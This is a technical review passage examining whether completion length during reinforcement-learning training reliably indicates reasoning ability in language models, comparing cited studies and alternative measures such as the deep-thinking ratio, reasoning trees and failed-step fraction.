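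Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. After 600 steps, it scored 23.3% on AIME 2024 in on-policy mode, 20.8% in partial mode and 19.7% with ordinary training. They write that length is "highly associated" with performance, but they also observe that performance tended to improve while length was falling, citing steps 310–330 and 340–350 of a SortedRL run and steps 480–550 of the ordinary one.

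Those windows are weak evidence for short answers, because the researchers seem to have chosen them after seeing the curves. Fewer truncated answers could also have both raised scores and lowered length. At similar validation scores, SortedRL models wrote longer answers than models with ordinary training, so a given length corresponds to different levels of ability depending on the training method, even when the starting model is the same.

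The audio experiments show length collapsing, exploding and staying level while accuracy improved every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for 400 steps with three rewards and tested it on three sets of questions about speech, sound and music:

| Reward | Length during training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
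| Correct answer and format | Fell almost to zero | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| The same, plus written criteria for the reasoning | Grew without settling | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| The same, plus a length penalty | Stayed level | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

The run with stable length did best, and the researchers link its length to its accuracy. But the run whose reasoning almost disappeared still gained 10 points on MMAU, compared with 12.8 for the best run. The rewards also encourage different behavior, so the written criteria may have caused most of the remaining 2.8-point improvement, regardless of length.

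The opposite also happens, with similar length curves leading to different results. In one experiment, *To Think or Not to Think* subtracted a length term from the reward for every answer, right or wrong:

reward = correctness − length / 6,144

Responses got shorter at first in all three Qwen3 models. In the 1.7B model, length collapsed after about step 35, and accuracy fell substantially. In the 4B model, length rose again, and many more responses contained no usable final answer. The 8B model's responses stayed short, and those with a final answer remained accurate. Length over the first 30 steps would not have distinguished these outcomes.

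The researchers attribute the 4B model's rebound mainly to wrong answers, which grew longer while correct ones kept getting shorter. The share of responses with a final answer fell, which suggests that the mix of answers changed too.

The three models differ in size, which may explain their different outcomes. *DLER* (Liu et al.), a study of truncation as a length penalty, avoids this problem by training the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in two ways. One run normalized rewards within each group of answers, as GRPO does, and the other normalized them across the whole batch. Answers became steadily shorter in both runs. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell in the first run but recovered with batch-wide normalization.

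### Do researchers treat length as evidence of ability?

Some researchers infer a model's ability directly from how its completion length changes during training. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes length as "an indicator of training stability and model capability". In its main run, length rose, fell, rose again and settled above the level reached by ordinary PPO. The paper interprets the first rise as giving the model room to explore complex reasoning, the dip as a transition, and the recovery as a sign of superior reasoning.

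The model may well have gone through those stages, but a similar explanation would fit almost any curve. If both rising and falling length count as progress, a developer can't use length to decide which runs to stop. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had specified beforehand which curve would mean that the model was getting worse.

In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that preserves some randomness in the model's choice of words at points where a solution could go in several directions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a limit of 3,072 tokens, answers became shorter at first under every method they compared. Answers later grew slightly under the methods that preserve randomness, including PAEC.

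PAEC also achieved higher average accuracy than GRPO, 41.6% compared with 35.5%, when the researchers took the model's most common answer to each problem. Although length recovered, Yang and colleagues call it a "diagnostic of generation behavior rather than direct evidence of reasoning quality". They chose which saved version of the model to test based on its results on problems from the 2023 AIME.

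A change in completion length during training shows that the model is writing differently, but only grading its answers can show whether the change helps.

### Length as an alarm

A sudden change in length can still be a good reason to inspect a run. *JustRL* (2025) lists runaway length and oscillating rewards among the common signs of instability. It tracks length alongside reward and the randomness of the model's output. The share of truncated answers is often more informative than the mean length, because it shows how many answers never finished.

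The best evidence that truncation is a warning sign of instability comes from large training runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that instability often accompanied truncation and calls a high truncation rate "a reliable warning signal". In a stable run with an 8-billion-parameter model, truncation stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. In another, with a limit of 34,000 tokens, it briefly reached about 4% and then fell below 2%, so a short spike does not necessarily indicate instability. Runs can also tolerate some truncation if enough complete answers remain in each batch.

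Truncation can cause instability as well as reveal it. Liu and colleagues found that truncation greatly increases the variance of rewards, which makes GRPO's estimates of each answer's advantage less accurate and can lower performance.

Answer length can reveal a problem while scores are still improving. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports an example from on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's predictions about them. As training continued, Intern-S2-Preview's answers grew sharply longer, and more of them repeated themselves or hit the length limit. Its scores still rose modestly, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem. The same problem was worse in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and lowered its scores.

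Repetition needs to be checked separately from length, since a long response may contain useful reasoning. When *To Think or Not to Think* rewarded length instead of penalizing it, responses quickly approached the length limit. Only about 35% of the 1.7B model's responses and 40% of the 8B model's contained a final answer, although the accuracy of those answers barely changed. For example, if 80% of final answers are correct but only 35% of responses contain one, the model solves a problem 28% of the time.

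The researchers then measured the share of sentences containing phrases typical of reasoning that goes in circles. Under the reward for length, this share was higher in steps 31–45 than in steps 1–15, and it rose most where answers had grown most. They chose the phrases by reading outputs from unstable periods, so the share was likely to be higher there, and some of the phrases also appear in legitimate checking. Still, together with the missing answers, the increase is good evidence that much of the extra text was unproductive.

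Large swings in length may be another warning sign, but the evidence is thinner. *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought* (2025) compares models that imitated three different sets of worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Length stabilized in two runs but kept fluctuating in the third, which the researchers say may make it prone to collapse. After training, the third model often failed to finish its answers, hitting the length limit about 45% of the time on AIME 2025, compared with 2% and 6% for the others. The paper doesn't report that the run collapsed.

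Growing length can signal a problem without showing its cause, which may be a training setting. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports such a case in models trained to write programs. Some developers "mask" truncated answers, or leave them out of the update. As more of these answers were masked, length grew faster and came closer to the limit, though masking only 30% of them made length grow about as fast as masking all of them. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then declined.

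The best results came from masking only truncated answers that weren't repetitive. To check for repetition, the software compared an answer's last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. Masking probably lengthens answers because it removes the penalty for reaching the length limit.

### The costs of misreading length

Treating length as a measure of ability can lead developers to stop good runs. A rule that stopped training when answers became very short would have ended the plain GRPO run on audio questions, and possibly lost most of its 10-point gain on MMAU. Long answers can also make a fixable run look hopeless. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), many good answers exceeded the length limit, and the software masked all of them. This left too few answers in each group for their rewards to differ, so the model stopped learning and the reward went flat. The loss did not show the cause. Raising the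 limit fixed the problem, but a developer who took the flat reward and long answers to mean that the model could not improve further would have given up.

Developers can also miss improvements that don't change length, such as the late recoveries in accuracy that Wu and colleagues observed. This matters for safety as well as cost, because a developer who waits for answers to get longer before testing for dangerous abilities may test too late.

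The reverse mistake is to see a jump in ability where there is none. GRPO's division by length can make wrong answers keep getting longer after the reward has levelled off. A developer who mistakes this for emerging reasoning may pay for more training that doesn't help, or announce an ability the model doesn't have.

Length curves can also mislead people who set token limits for capability evaluations, because the mean is a poor guide to the length of the longest answers. In one batch of 512 answers with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues found that 80% finished within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% reached the limit. An evaluator who set a limit slightly above the mean would cut off many of the longer answers, including correct solutions to hard problems.

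The training limit is also an unsafe guide for setting the test limit. *To Think or Not to Think* trained its models with a limit of 6,144 tokens but tested them with a limit of 16,384. In the test, the 4B model trained with plain GRPO averaged 9,335 tokens on AIME 2025 and solved 48.9% of the problems. Keeping the training limit would have cut off a large share of those answers and lowered the model's measured accuracy. Evaluators can check for this by raising the limit until accuracy stops improving and reporting how many answers still reach it.

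## What measures say more about reasoning than length?

Completion length counts every token equally, whether the token completes a hard calculation or repeats the question. Several research groups have looked for measures that separate useful reasoning from filler, using either the model's internal predictions or the structure of its trace. These measures often predict correctness better than length does, but the advantage is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The experiments also use finished models, so they don't show whether any of the measures could track reasoning quality during training.

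### Finding the tokens that settle late

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose the deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens in an answer whose predictions keep changing until the model's last few layers. A model normally converts only its last layer's output into a prediction of the next token. Chen and colleagues convert every layer's output in the same way, which shows which token the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer.

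They then measure how far each layer's prediction is from the last layer's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

distance = H((p + q) / 2) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

Here p and q are the two layers' probabilities for every possible next token, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If an early layer gives "12" a probability of 1 and the last layer gives "13" a probability of 1, the distance is 1. If the early layer instead gives each of the two tokens a probability of 0.5, the distance is about 0.31.

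A token settles at the first layer where the distance is 0.5 or less. It counts as a deep-thinking token if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the stack, which means layer 31 or later in a model with 36 layers. The measure is then:

deep-thinking ratio = deep-thinking tokens / all tokens

In an invented model with seven layers, only layers 6 and 7 count as deep. Suppose it writes the three tokens "sum", "is" and "13", with these distances from the last layer:

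| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sum" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | Layer 4 |
| "is" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Layer 2 |
| "13" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | Layer 6 |

Only "13" settles late, so the ratio is 1/3. Similarly, in the paper's own illustration, words such as "and" settle early, while tokens that follow an equals sign settle late. An answer settles earlier when the model repeats it, so repetition should lower the ratio.

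The definition of settling is fairly loose. If the last layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer counts as settled once it gives that token a probability of about 30%. A prediction that comes close to the final one, moves away and returns counts as settled the first time it comes close. The formula uses the smallest distance reached so far, which is meant to prevent this, but that doesn't change which layer reaches the threshold first.

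### Does the ratio beat length?

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings each, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Each variant answered every question 25 times. The researchers sorted the answers into five bins by ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins, then did the same for token count.

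Over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the average correlation with accuracy was −0.594 for token count and 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio. These figures make the ratio look much better than it is, because a negative correlation is just as useful for prediction as a positive one of the same size. Anyone who prefers shorter answers gets a correlation of +0.594. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.594 and 0.687, and it varies a lot by model:

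| Model | Reversed length | Deep-thinking ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | −0.47 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.78 | 0.48 |

Reversed length did better than the ratio for four of the eight variants and in 12 of the 32 combinations. The ratio's overall lead comes from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, whose longer answers tended to be more accurate. Without that variant, reversed length leads 0.75 to 0.68.

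Chen and colleagues object that reversing the sign is "purely post hoc", since it relies on having seen that shorter answers did better. The low-effort variant shows why that matters. But shorter answers were better in 29 of the 32 combinations, and a higher ratio was better in 30.

Each correlation is also based on only five points, so on its own it would need to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant. A high correlation also doesn't mean a large effect. Bins whose accuracies rise from 60% to 64% can give the same perfect correlation as bins whose accuracies rise from 50% to 90%.

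The results for two other measures in the comparison raise a further doubt. One measure is the average log probability of an answer's tokens. The other is negative perplexity, which is calculated from that average and ranks the answers in the same order, so both should produce the same five bins. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation is 0.616 for log probability and −0.677 for negative perplexity. Different spacing between the five points can't explain a difference that large, so at least one of the values probably comes from a different calculation.

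Difficulty may affect the bins too. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they formed their bins within each question. If they pooled the questions, the bins with low ratios may contain more answers to hard problems. They follow a method from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, in which Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ranked five answers to each question by length and compared accuracy at each rank. Every rank covers the same questions, so difficulty can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks. On a simple counting task with five irrelevant mathematical statements in the prompt, they found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer.

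### The ratio measures concentration, not effort

Chen and colleagues use the ratio of deep-thinking tokens to all tokens to measure how much effort a model puts into an answer, but an answer with a lower ratio can contain more deep-thinking tokens in total. In one of their examples, GPT-OSS-120B answered an AIME geometry problem twice. The correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while the wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The correct answer therefore contained about 710 deep-thinking tokens and the wrong one about 3,850, so by total count the model put over five times as much effort into the wrong answer.

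Likewise, when GPT-OSS-120B reasoned at a higher effort setting, its accuracy rose but its ratio fell. The researchers suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings. The ratio would also be hard to use during training, because it could fall as accuracy improved if a model learned to solve harder problems by reasoning for longer.

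The result also depends on the choice of distance measure. On AIME 2025, the correlation between GPT-OSS-120B's ratio and accuracy was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.698 with the related Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Using the ratio to choose among answers to the same problem is a better test, because difficulty is then fixed. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 answers to each problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy to 94.7%, from 92.7% for a vote over all 48 answers. A vote over the shortest half scored 87.3%. The method also used about half as many tokens as the full vote, because it estimates each answer's ratio from the first 50 tokens and stops generating those with low estimates.

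However, a vote over 24 answers chosen at random would save half the tokens too, and the paper doesn't include that comparison. It is also odd that ratios from the first 50 tokens worked as well as ratios from whole answers, which reached 94.0%. The answers averaged about 6,400 tokens, and the first 50 usually do little more than restate the problem. If the effect is real, the ratio may reflect a promising start, which would fit the finding in *Re²* that many wrong answers go astray early.

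### Turning a trace into a tree

Another approach is to analyze how the parts of a trace fit together. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LCoT2Tree, which converts a trace into a tree. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, first summarizes the trace as a numbered list of main steps. LCoT2Tree then splits the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps and labels it as continuing the previous thought, exploring an alternative, backtracking or checking.

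The last stage builds the tree. If a thought belongs to a later step than the previous thought, the tool attaches it below that thought. Otherwise, the tool goes back to the most recent thought from an earlier step and starts a new branch there. Suppose a model sets up an equation, solves it, decides the equation was wrong, sets up another, solves that and checks the result. The tree has two branches, one with two thoughts and one with three. A trace of the same length that went straight through five steps would have a single branch.

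Jiang and colleagues used these trees to test how well length alone predicts correctness. They collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers from each of five models on each of four benchmarks. For each set, they trained one classifier that saw only the answer's length and another, a graph neural network, that saw the tree. A guess would be right half the time. The table gives the share of new answers that each classifier labelled correctly, averaged over the five models:

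| Benchmark | Length alone | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (hardest level) | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| All four combined | 66.4% | 71.0% |

Length is informative, especially in programming, where the tree added only one percentage point. On MMLU-Pro, length was not much better than guessing, so a length cutoff learned from programming problems would be a poor guide to answers about law or history.

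These figures probably overstate how well either classifier measures reasoning quality. The correct and wrong answers come from a mix of problems, so a classifier can do well just by detecting that a trace comes from a hard problem. The comparison also favours the tree classifier, which is a neural network and can learn complicated patterns, whereas the length classifier can only learn a single cutoff. A neural network given the length and the number of times the model wrote "wait" would be a stronger baseline.

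Choosing among ten answers to the same programming problem avoids the first of these difficulties. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 61.5% of a set of hard problems when the tree classifier was used to pick the answer, and 56.9% when the researchers picked the shortest one. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 52.6% and 47.4%. These percentages are consistent with sets of 65 and 57 problems, which would mean that each model solved three more problems with the classifier.

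Jiang and colleagues also examined which parts of a tree were associated with wrong answers. Wrong answers often had too many branches, but others had almost none and skipped several steps. That may be one reason neither a long nor a short trace is reliably good. The researchers acknowledge that a tree can't show an arithmetic slip in a well-organized solution, and that some answers with badly flawed trees were correct.

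### How many steps lead nowhere?

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, use a simpler measure, the failed-step fraction:

failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned branches / all steps

If a model spends eight of its 20 steps on an approach it later abandons, the fraction of abandoned steps is 0.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided each trace into steps and marked the abandoned ones, without seeing the correct answer. Unlike the redundancy measure in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, this measure applies to wrong answers as well as correct ones.

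Feng and colleagues controlled for question difficulty more carefully than the two studies above. Ten models each answered 300 competition mathematics problems and all of GPQA Diamond 16 times. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the question's average from both the measure and the correctness score, so the correlations reflect only differences between answers to the same question. A lower failed-step fraction correlated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both sets, and shorter length did so for most of them.

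The researchers then tested whether abandoned branches actually cause errors. They took wrong answers to mathematics problems, cut them off just after the last abandoned branch, and had the model continue from there. They compared this with continuing from just before the branch, and with replacing the branch by a short summary. These are the shares of continuations that reached the correct answer:

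| Model | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

This is good evidence that a failed attempt does harm even after the model has given up on it. The harm doesn't come from length alone, since even a short summary of the failed attempt cancelled most of the benefit of removing it. In the same test on GPT-OSS-120B, removing the first abandoned branch raised success from 28.1% to 36.4%, while replacing it with a summary raised success only to 29.5%.

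The failed-step fraction is the most convincing of these alternatives to length, but it takes a lot of compute because another language model has to read every trace. It also requires the full trace, which some developers hide. The deep-thinking ratio requires access to the model's internal layers, so outside researchers can calculate it only for models with public weights.

### When length follows familiarity

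Measures that count written steps rely on those steps being related to the work a problem requires. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this with mazes, where difficulty can be defined exactly as the number of operations a standard search algorithm called A* needs to find a route. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining.

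The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, all generated with Wilson's algorithm. Each maze came with a trace (a written record of A*'s operations) followed by the route. On new mazes of the same kind, the model found a valid route 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more operations. On mazes generated with a different algorithm, trace length had no visible relation to difficulty.

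The model also failed on the simplest possible task, finding a valid route in only five of 100 grids without walls. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, so anyone who judged difficulty by length would have classed an empty grid among the hardest problems.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the link between length and difficulty can break down on unfamiliar problems. The model imitated a search record and could barely solve the empty grids, so its long traces there may only show what a model writes when it can't solve the problem.

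*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that five large reasoning models wrote longer traces for puzzles that took people longer. The rank correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.30. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, showed no such pattern. The content of a trace also affects the answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models increasingly long portions of a trace and found that accuracy rose mainly because of relevant content.

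Still, the maze result applies to any count of visible steps, including branches in a tree and words such as "wait". If a model writes twice as many steps on a new benchmark, the problems may be harder, or they may look unlike its training data. A developer can check by testing the model on easy problems in an unfamiliar format. If those traces also get longer, the extra steps are weak evidence of difficulty.

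### A better way to report length

Most developers won't build a reasoning tree for every answer, but they can report length more informatively with data they already have. Wu and colleagues recommend plotting length separately for correct and wrong answers, and measuring accuracy at several token budgets from 2,000 to 32,000. It also helps to split the results by difficulty and to report the thinking trace separately from the final solution.

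The share of truncated answers belongs beside accuracy figures because it can differ between the conditions being compared. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares models with and without thinking, under a limit of 32,768 tokens. On AIME problems, an 8-billion-parameter model hit the limit in 9.2% of its answers with thinking and 6.8% without. The study also reports how many answers the grader could read. A small Gemma model scored 35.9% on GPQA Diamond when unreadable answers counted as wrong, and 38.6% when the researchers left them out.

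Truncation can matter even more at small budgets. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that on AIME 2025, every trace that converged was correct and every trace that didn't was wrong. Accuracy on such a test mostly measures whether the model finishes within the budget.

*DoubtLess* (2026) describes a method for shortening reasoning and measures how the number of thinking tokens changes on problems that the model solved in every run, both with and without the method. Using only these problems prevents a change in the mix of correct and wrong answers from looking like a change in conciseness. However, they are mostly the easier problems, so the measure can't replace results on hard ones. Feng and colleagues count characters instead of tokens to compare models with different tokenizers.

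In an invented example, a developer tests two saved versions of a model on programming problems, collecting 100 answers to easy problems and 100 to hard ones. Each answer is limited to 16,000 tokens.

| Measure | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, all answers | 6,370 | 3,180 |
| Mean thinking trace | 6,010 | 2,784 |
| Mean final solution, in finished answers | 400 | 400 |
| Truncated answers | 10% | 1% |
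| Easy problems, correct | 88%, 2,000 tokens | 92%, 2,000 tokens |
| Easy problems, wrong | 12%, 4,000 tokens | 8%, 4,000 tokens |
| Hard problems, correct | 50%, 9,000 tokens | 20%, 9,000 tokens |
| Hard problems, wrong | 50%, 12,000 tokens | 80%, 3,000 tokens |
| Accuracy with 4,000 tokens | 44% | 47% |
| Accuracy with 8,000 tokens | 54% | 50% |
| Accuracy with 16,000 tokens | 69% | 56% |

The first row shows length falling by half. Nearly all of the fall comes from hard problems, where the model now stops after about 3,000 tokens and solves 20% instead of 50%. Its correct answers and programs are exactly as long as before, so the fall doesn't show that it has learned to keep only the essential steps. The developer should keep the version from step 200, unless users will limit the model to about 4,000 tokens, where the later version is slightly better.
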